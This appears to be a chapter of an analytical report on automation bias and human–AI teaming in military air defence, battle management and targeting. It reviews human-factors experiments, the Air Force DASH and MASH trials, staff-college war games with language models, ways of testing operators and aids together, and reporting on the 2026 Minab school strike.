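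Experienced people are also vulnerable. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when it was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than one that raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

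In a survey experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most likely to follow an AI's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make a unit more likely to accept wrong advice. But the respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and knowing about AI in general is different from knowing when a particular aid fails.

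Language models produce the same problem in professional work. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the doctors might have made the same mistakes alone. Even so, the course, their professional knowledge and access to other sources did not fully protect them from the errors.

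### Whether experts show the same trade-off

Students took part in all but four of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale power station simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on how well crews handled failures did not appear.

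Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

1. The aid never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and an aid that helps people manage faults may well help with that.
2. The situation awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
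3. The crews' own ratings indicated that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but the analysis gave these little weight.
4. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.
5. Nobody measured routine performance, so there was no trade-off to examine.

The first objection is the strongest. An airliner losing its transponder while the aid is working is a different problem for a command post than the aid itself mislabeling the airliner. Jamieson and Skraaning tested something like the lost transponder, but the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had an aid that mislabeled an aircraft. The third objection is weaker because people judge their own awareness poorly, as Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found.

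Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). In an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. On that view, results from simple tasks will not predict how people behave in a control room, so designers should build up principles from studies of real work. This is a fair warning about numbers such as −0.34. But Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers were professionals, and their performance fell with an imperfect aid, so the general problem isn't confined to students.

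Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for real work settings. A command post can't settle it by choosing a degree of automation from the literature. It would have to test the aid with its own crews, first when the aid gives correct answers in unusual situations and then when it gives wrong ones.

### When most alerts are wrong

As with Patriot in 2003, even an accurate aid can raise many false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 track in 100 is hostile, and the aid is right 95% of the time about both hostile and harmless aircraft. Over 10,000 tracks, it would produce these results:

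| | Aid alerts | Aid stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts (16%) are correct. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, while the crew would find that most alerts were false. There are so many false alerts mainly because so many of the aircraft are harmless. For half of its alerts to be correct, the aid would have to misidentify fewer than 1 in 100 harmless aircraft. For nine in ten to be correct, it could misidentify only about 1 in 940.

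An alert is more likely to be correct during a raid. If half of the tracks are hostile, 95% of the alerts will be right. An operator who learned to doubt the aid on quiet days would then doubt it at the worst time, and one who learned to trust it during a raid would endanger airliners the following week. The console could help by showing how often recent alerts of the same kind were correct, although a post doesn't always find out whether an alert was correct.

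Operators who see many false alarms tend to respond to alarms less often. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who responded to a random 16% of the alerts in the table would catch 15 of the 100 hostile aircraft. Real operators would choose better than at random, but they would need a quick way to tell true alerts from false ones.

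The silent tracks pose a different problem because only 5 of the 9,410 are hostile, or about one in 1,900. An operator who spent 30 seconds checking each track would need almost 16 hours, on average, to find a hostile one. Nobody will keep that up, and people also search less well when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, observers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did.

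Telling the crew to "monitor the aid" therefore makes little sense without saying which tracks to check. A post could limit the checks to the silent tracks that would be most dangerous if the aid were wrong, such as those flying towards the airfield with no matching flight. This saves time, but an attacker who looks like a scheduled airliner would escape the extra check.

### The Navy's displays for decisions under stress

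The Navy's research programme after the Vincennes shootdown, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), tried to improve the crew's view of the evidence. Hutchins and colleagues describe a prototype aid that plotted each aircraft's height against its distance from the ship. A climb or descent appeared as a line, so the crew did not have to compare successive numbers. Another panel listed the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions each view required.

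Eight teams of experienced Navy officers tried the prototype in demanding simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. They worked with either their usual system alone or that system plus the prototype. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early on and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. They also spent less time clarifying the situation over the few voice circuits the crew shares.

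This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants were experts doing something close to their job. But there were only eight teams, and the researchers who built the prototype also ran the test. Since the teams received all the new displays together, nobody can tell how much the height plot contributed. More defensive actions are good only if the officers direct them at real threats, so a trial like this should count actions against harmless aircraft separately.

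The height plot takes little time to read and uses some screen space. The evidence panel takes more attention, and it depends on software or an operator sorting each fact correctly. On the Vincennes, a panel listing the aircraft's climb under "evidence against" would have given any crew member who read it a reason to doubt that the aircraft was attacking.

### Showing the aid's reasoning and uncertainty

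Designers often hope that an aid will be safer if operators can see what it is doing and why. According to lecture slides hosted by NASA, this transparency supports situation awareness and so can reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. A recent Army experiment found that it can also have the opposite effect.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 qualified Army aviators perform several flight-related tasks at once on a computer. Software estimated their workload to decide when automation should take on a task. The display showed the automation's state and reasons in some sessions but not in others. The automation either took over a task by itself or waited for the aviator to hand it over. Each aviator tried all four combinations of display and handover.

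The transparent display increased workload and made the aviators worse at monitoring and multitasking. This effect was large, with the display accounting for about a third of the relevant variation (η² = 0.35). When the display hid the automation's reasons, the aviators understood the situation better and were better at anticipating what would happen next (η² = 0.29). The extra information did not significantly raise trust.

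Letting the aviators decide when to hand over a task had a clearer benefit. It strongly preserved their understanding during the change (η² = 0.58), improved how well their reliance matched the automation, and reduced unnecessary monitoring. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers, with explanations shown only in certain phases or on request. The main drawback is that overloaded operators have to notice the overload and act on it, which may be hardest when they most need help.

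The experiment is not a good reason to hide an aid's evidence. The aviators were dividing tasks with automation, whereas an air defence officer has to decide whether a label is correct. The main results concern workload, awareness and trust, and don't show whether a more open display helps people catch wrong advice. The results do show that designers have to allow for the attention an explanation takes up. A console that displays five recent heights takes less attention to read than one that displays every step of its reasoning.

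Showing people an aid's uncertainty has worked better in at least one realistic study. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence, and the others knew only its overall reliability. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to try a different response when their first one failed. The method depends on the aid being less confident when it is wrong. A classifier can be very confident about a type of aircraft that was missing from its training data, so testers should check whether, say, labels marked 90% are right nine times in ten.

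Written explanations carry a different risk, because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help, and explanations also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

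Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when it linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Developers should therefore be wary of removing contradictions from an assistant's answers. If an assistant writes that an aircraft is "descending to attack" and then lists rising altitudes, the operator has a clue that something is wrong. A second model that edits the answer for consistency might remove that clue.

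The safer design for a watch officer who asks about an unidentified track is therefore a short answer in which each claim links to the radar record, flight plan or report behind it. The officer will need time to open those links, and the time budget for an aircraft first seen at 60 km allows 30 seconds for the check, which might be enough for the heights and one report. A planner with two days can read everything and would gain more from full explanations, but is also more likely to read ten persuasive paragraphs without opening any sources.

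### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy, suggested by Endsley's point about anchoring, is to make operators commit to a judgement before they see the aid's. Suppose an operator judges the flagged tracks in the table of 10,000 without knowing the aid's answers, is also right 95% of the time about both kinds of aircraft, and errs independently of the aid. The operator would confirm 90 of the 95 correct alerts and only 25 of the 495 false ones. When both said "hostile", they would be right 78% of the time, compared with 16% for the aid alone.

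An operator who sees the label first may be much less useful. If seeing the label leads the operator to accept all of the true alerts and half of the false ones, only 28% of the confirmed alerts will be correct. Even the independent check rejects about 5 real attackers, in addition to the 5 the aid missed. The check is independent only if the operator uses different evidence from the aid, since two judgements based on the same faulty IFF reply are hardly better than one.

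Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them make their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a buyer who judges systems by user satisfaction might reject the safer design.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also became more attached to their own answer, so when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

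The time budget suggests that this could work in air defence too. After the radio challenges, the crew has 80 seconds left. If the operator takes 20 seconds to make a judgement while the aid runs separately for 10, 60 seconds remain when the aid's answer appears. If both answers are "harmless", the crew can use that time for something else. If the answers differ, or both are "hostile", a 30-second check leaves 30 seconds, ten fewer than in the original sequence.

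It is hard to decide which tracks the console should prompt operators to judge. If it prompts them only when the aid has detected something suspicious, they will soon learn that a prompt means "hostile", and their judgement will no longer be an independent check. The console would have to prompt them about some unremarkable tracks as well. In a watch with 200 tracks, the aid would raise about 12 alerts. With 12 other tracks mixed in, operators would make 24 judgements, which would take eight minutes at 20 seconds each. They would have time for this on a quiet watch but not if all the alerts arrived together, so a specification should state when they may skip the step.

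### Training that includes failures

Letting crews experience an aid's mistakes seems to reduce over-reliance more than just telling them it can be wrong. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the information behind the aid's advice, though still not all of it. The training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

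None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included this kind of training, so a well-prepared crew's performance might drop less after a failure than those experiments found. Professional operators have usually seen their equipment go wrong, which could partly explain why they sometimes do better than students.

Trainers need to simulate several kinds of failure. If the aid always shows an obvious error message when it fails, crews will learn to wait for one before doubting the aid. They also need to see it label a climbing airliner hostile with full confidence, miss an attacker, and use an outdated flight list. The exercise should also include cases in which the aid is right and the operator's first impression is wrong. Otherwise crews may learn to reject every surprising recommendation, which could be as deadly in a missile attack as accepting every one.

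Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids that problem but can include only failures that someone has anticipated. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies as well as set responses, such as how to work out a problem from what the operator already knows. When the aid gives an unexpected label, one such strategy is to look for evidence it did not use.

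Repeated practice is a more demanding remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator time if that was impractical. During quiet watches, an air defence crew could identify some tracks without the aid's labels, while a second operator could still see the labels. This would preserve the skill of recognising a climb from successive radar sweeps, but the crew would work more slowly and make a few more mistakes.

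Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. Buyers tend to plan less training because the aid does more of the work. The Army did this with Patriot after 1991, according to Hawley. A more realistic budget would include simulator hours in the price of the aid and increase them when a new version makes failures rarer.

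## Testing operators and aids together

A crew may behave differently with an aid than its designers and trainers predicted, so a buyer has to test the two together. The aid's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well they will perform together. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, while the control group had only the usual sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the control group 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the control group. The doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 partly because nobody had trained them to use it.

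Suppose the invented air defence aid labels 100 aircraft and gets 90 right. The number of correct final labels is 90, plus the aid's mistakes the operator corrects, minus the correct labels the operator overrules.

| Operator | Mistakes corrected | Correct labels overruled | Final labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks well | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Distrusts the aid | 6 | 15 | 81 |

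Now suppose the supplier improves the aid so that it gets 94 right. The operator who used to check well becomes less careful, corrects only one of the six remaining mistakes and still overrules two correct labels. The final score is 93, so the better aid produces a slightly worse result.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices for their relevance to agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps with little instruction. It treats operators' reliance on the software as part of the software's performance, but leaves the assessment of human supervision to later work because that requires experiments with people.

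### Scenarios and comparisons

Test scenarios need to include cases in which the aid fails, and testers need to know the right answer in each. For the invented post, one case might be a late airliner that the aid fails to match to a flight because the aid's flight list is out of date. Testers should pair it with a similar case in which the list is current and the aid is right. Otherwise they can't tell an operator who noticed the outdated list from one who rejects everything the aid proposes.

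Frequent failures keep people alert, so a realistic test needs a long run of correct answers from the aid before its first mistake. Each crew can experience that first mistake only once, so a tester who wants 20 observations of it needs 20 crews, which is expensive. Testers can observe later failures in the same session without adding crews, but the crew will probably look more careful than it would be in service.

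Testers should give the same kinds of problem to operators alone, to the aid alone, and to both together. Operators working alone should have their normal equipment, since the aid would replace or supplement it. Comparing the joint result with that of operators alone shows whether the aid is worth having, and comparing it with that of the aid alone shows whether the operator adds anything as a safeguard.

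Practice can distort the comparison. If every crew works without the aid on Monday and with it on Friday, some of the improvement may come from the extra experience. Testers can avoid this by writing two equally difficult sets of problems and randomly assigning crews to start with or without the aid. They should also use each set both with and without the aid, in case one set turns out to be easier.

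A Brazilian Air Force study shows what is missed when operators and aids are tested only separately. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four image analysts and an offline language model the same ten-question test on identifying electronic equipment. They write in the abstract that the model matched the human score of 8 out of 10, but three of the analysts scored 10 and only the fourth scored 8. The model took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, against an average of 26.5 for the analysts. When it also gave the reasons an analyst would need to check its answers, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. Nobody took the test with the model's help, so the study can't show whether it would make an analyst faster or more accurate. Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to have the same analysts use the model to write a reconnaissance report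 next.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because an aid can improve one while making another worse.

| Measure | How testers take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Compare labels with the simulator's record, or have experts score plans without knowing who made them | Experts may disagree about a plan, and a good decision can turn out badly |
| Time | Time the crew from the start of the problem to its decision | A clock that stops when the aid answers leaves out the checking |
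| Workload | Ask operators to rate the demands of the task afterwards | Ratings depend on memory, and a low rating may mean that the operator had stopped paying attention |
| Situation awareness, by freezing | Stop the simulator, blank the screens and ask questions | It interrupts the work and rewards memory |
| Situation awareness, in real time | Ask questions while the work continues | The questions add to the work and may draw attention to something the operator had missed |

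Mica Endsley developed the best-known freezing method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Testers stop the simulator at unpredictable moments and ask questions covering all three levels of awareness. They score the answers against the simulator's record, so the result doesn't depend on the operator's opinion. But an operator who knows where to find an aircraft's height may not remember it when the screen goes blank. The method also can't be used in live operations, because testers can't pause them.

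Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the screens on. The operator first signals that they are ready for a question, and the delay before that signal roughly indicates their workload. The tester then asks something like "Which of these two tracks is climbing?" and times the answer. A quick answer may mean that the operator already knew, or only that the display makes the information easy to find. In a 2021 review, Endsley found the freezing method more sensitive to differences between conditions, but she developed that method and is not a neutral judge of it.

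With either method, a question can spoil the test by drawing the operator's attention to a planted failure. If a tester asks which tracks are climbing while the aid is mislabelling a climbing airliner, the operator may look at the airliner's height for the first time. Testers should hold questions about that aircraft until the crew has decided what to do about it.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Dantas and colleagues used it after their analysts had written a reconnaissance report by hand. On a seven-point scale, the average was 6.0 for mental demand and 4.2 overall. They see this as strong support for an aid that finds the relevant passages in the manual. The ratings show that the present job is hard, but the aid could replace searching with checking,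 and the ratings don't measure how hard the checking would be.

### The Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments

The US Air Force has published figures from several recent trials of AI in battle management, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military programmers build software for part of battle management, as the Air Force breaks it down, and military personnel try it in a simulated fight.

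The first DASH, in April 2025, dealt with deciding which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how four industry teams and one military team worked with US and Canadian air battle managers. The battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software.

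DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that six industry teams and one military team took part, and that the final demonstrations compared crews working with and without the software. In DASH 3, in September, the same number of teams worked with US, Canadian and British operators on whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and jamming support. Henley (2026) gives the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

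The Air Force combined all three functions in May 2026 in a larger event called MASH, the first event in the series in which Space Force personnel took an active part. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that six industry teams and one military team supplied the software and that four allied nations observed. Another DASH followed in July 2026, and a Space Force officer led the crew. Its tools were meant to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

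The main published results mix figures for people, for software and for the two together.

| Event | Published result | Whose result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Average decision time fell seven-fold | People with software |
| DASH 1 | Answers to more than twice as many problems as people alone, and three times as many valid solutions | Software alone |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, and 30 times as many options as crews without software | Software alone |
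| DASH 2 | 70% of one tool's recommendations valid; one correction would have raised this above 90% | Software alone |
| DASH 3 | Courses of action in under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool | Software alone |
| DASH 3 | Courses of action in about 19 minutes; 48% valid | People alone |
| MASH | Five or six taskings in the time of one | People with software, in one captain's account |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | None |

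The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is the only measured result for people and software together. The unaided scenario came first, so practice may have contributed to the gain, though probably not enough to explain a change that large. The release says that machine errors were "on par with human error" but gives neither error rate.

News reports can blur the difference between the software's performance and the team's. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* says the aids doubled the number of dilemmas humans could address. The official quoted in the release said the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone, but nobody reported how many of those responses a person read.

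The DASH 2 figures are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds and the operators took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. He also said the machine produced ten courses of action to the operators' three, which is roughly a threefold difference rather than thirtyfold. The officials may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task, but the public can't tell which.

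Claude added that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one kind of error, the machine proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A participating captain told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The official release mentions the 70% case but describes the software's accuracy as equal to people's.

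The 97% and 48% figures from DASH 3 compare the best tool with people in general. A fairer comparison would give the results for every tool and every crew. Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

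These caveats weaken the claim that AI plans better than experienced staff in their own field, but they do much less to weaken the narrower claim that good software can beat people who have an hour to solve unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data. That situation may be common in war. The DASH 3 simulation also lacked weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 was therefore a limited test of the sort of error Claude had described two months after DASH 2. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs.

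MASH raised a new problem, compounding errors, because each simulation linked three tools from different companies. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in only 73% of cases. At 97% each, the figure is 91%. A crew might catch an early error before it reaches the next tool, but only if the combined display shows the intermediate results. The release gives no validity or error figures. It quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. In July Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that initial trends resembled the earlier results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*).

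The July 2026 event compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the research lead as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources, but includes no workload scores. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) dates the release to 8 September. Companies could see performance measurements after each trial, which helps development but also lets them tune their software to the exercise. A final test should therefore use scenarios that no developer has seen.

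The releases in the series don't report how often crews accepted a wrong recommendation or rejected a right one. They also omit the validity of the decisions people made with the software, situation awareness scores, and the rules judges used to call a solution valid. The Air Force may hold some of this information, since its human performance researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2. A buyer with access should ask for it, because the public figures mostly show that software can produce many options quickly.

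### How long it takes to check the options

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If a battle manager needs 30 seconds to check each solution, checking one tool's solutions to a single problem would take about 2.5 hours, and checking all of that tool's solutions would take about 50 hours.

If 70% of the 300 options are valid, 90 are wrong. At 97%, only nine are wrong, but the battle manager still has to find them, and checking all 300 options still takes 2.5 hours. The two percentages come from different experiments and tasks, so they indicate only the scale of the problem.

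The software ranks its 300 options, and a crew will probably look at the first few rather than read them all. Checking five takes two and a half minutes. If each had an independent 70% chance of being valid, all five would be valid only 17% of the time, compared with 86% if each had a 97% chance. A good ranking would improve these odds, but a bad one could worsen them, since an option may rank highly only because the software doesn't account for its main flaw. For example, software that doesn't account for cloud could rank an infrared weapon first on a cloudy day.

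Errors can also share a cause. In one tool, a single correction would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, which in a set of 300 options means repairing at least 60 of the 90 wrong ones. Developers should therefore look for common faults and remove the affected options automatically before an operator sees them. For example, a simple weather rule could delete every option that relies on infrared when there is cloud.

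Checking can use up all the time that the software saves. Claude's figures are 16 minutes by hand and eight seconds by machine. A crew that checks 32 of the machine's options at 30 seconds each also spends 16 minutes. The crew may end up with a better plan, which would justify the time, but it has not decided any faster.

### War games with generative AI

Planning staffs usually have more time to check an aid's output than battle managers do. In May 2025 the US Army War College tested Donovan, Scale AI's generative AI system, in a classified war game about war plans for a theatre army, the headquarters that runs the Army's forces across a whole region. U.S. Army War College's *Issue Papers* calls the game the first of its kind. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan gave guesses for movement times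 instead of calculating them, could not reason reliably about geography and retained little of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. The licence funding did not cover improvements, so these faults remained.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 in which a team of staff officers could consult Donovan only after an early period of working without it. Once allowed to use it, the team immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, which the players realised 30 minutes into the game. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

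This is a clear example of automation bias among trained officers with time to think. But it is one remark in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no similar team working without AI, and such a team might also have become attached to a bad plan. Donovan was running GPT-4o, so its weakness at calculation is also poor evidence about current models. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but the officer's reason for accepting a mistake would apply to any model.

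In a second exercise, students proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about a situation without precedent. One omission is weak support for such a broad claim, especially as Taiwan was hardly an unprecedented subject and the exercise material had not mentioned it. The lead facilitator had also noticed students leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news, which suggests they might have done so without the software.

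Other colleges report more encouraging experiences. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a November 2025 war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which AI increased the amount of work done and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) used surveys and usage records to study a few students who had a language model in four planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College during 2024–25. Students used the model most at the start of planning, and those who kept using it reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu acknowledge that these students may have differed from the rest to begin with.

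The Marine Corps students were also more likely to consult the model outside their own specialties. An artillery officer was keener to use it when assigned to plan supplies or information operations. This is sensible, since the officer had more to learn from it there, but people are also least able to spot mistakes in fields they don't know. Testing aids only with experts in the relevant subject would therefore overstate how many errors ordinary users will catch.

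Chapa and Cantu did not compare the quality of plans made with and without the model. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in wider adoption, concedes that pilot projects have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. Staff colleges could gather this evidence fairly cheaply. They already divide students into small planning teams, so they could randomly assign an AI system to some of them and have instructors grade the plans without knowing which teams had it.

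### What a clean record proves

Suppose a supplier reports 20 trials in which the aid gave wrong advice and the operator caught it every time. If operators really miss such errors 15% of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 4%. That is unlikely but not impossible, so 20 clean trials leave room for a true failure rate of roughly 15%. A useful shortcut for this upper limit, at the usual 95% confidence, is to divide three by the number of trials. The exact limits are slightly lower:

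| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the trials cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Only trials in which the aid is wrong count towards this total. An aid that is right 95% of the time would need about 400 ordinary trials to produce 20 mistakes, which is another reason to plant them. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated trials of one crew may not be, because an alert crew might never fail in 20 trials while another crew fails often.

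Showing that an aid improves decisions can take even more data. Suppose crews choose correctly 80% of the time without it and 90% with it. Testers would need about 200 independent decisions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With only 20 decisions in each, the expected numbers of correct choices would be 16 and 18, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Test results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory between sessions may no longer be the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. They recommend continuing to monitor the agent in service, stating the conditions under which the old evidence stops being valid, and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the invented aid, those conditions might include a new model version, a new air route or a month without a planted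 error.

### What a buyer should ask to see

- Results for people alone, the aid alone and both together, on equally difficult problems, with the order of the conditions balanced.
- The number of trials in which the aid was wrong, and how often operators caught the mistake. The supplier should also report how often they rejected correct advice.
- Time from the start of the problem to a person's decision, including the checking.
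- The validity of the options that operators actually read, and the rules that judges used to score them.
- Workload and situation awareness scores for each condition, with the questions asked.
- Results for every crew and every version tested, including the worst.
- The exact configuration tested, and the changes that would require a new test.

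## What wartime use has shown about AI-assisted intelligence and targeting

Wartime use differs from even a careful test, which relies on problems written for the purpose. In a war, the records may be years old, the staff are in a hurry, and nobody may ever learn the right answer. The best-known wartime cases involve aids that help analysts choose targets and write reports. Armed forces have published very little about these cases, so most of the evidence comes from journalists quoting anonymous sources.

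### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

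The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American.

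All published accounts of the cause rely on unnamed sources. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that Central Command officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. The two newspapers may have shared some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent reports would be.

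In July, CNN reported that entries in two military target databases had carried warnings that users had to update information on Iranian targets before relying on it. 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of that report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the most detail. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the ones they considered most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were not updated, and some were a decade old. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". A satellite image from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard of the girls' school that the US struck.

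*Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet RT, relays an account from Bloomberg's sources that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site was a school. They said the analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached it. This fits CNN's version. The official entry carried a warning that it was old, and the information that would have corrected it was in another system.

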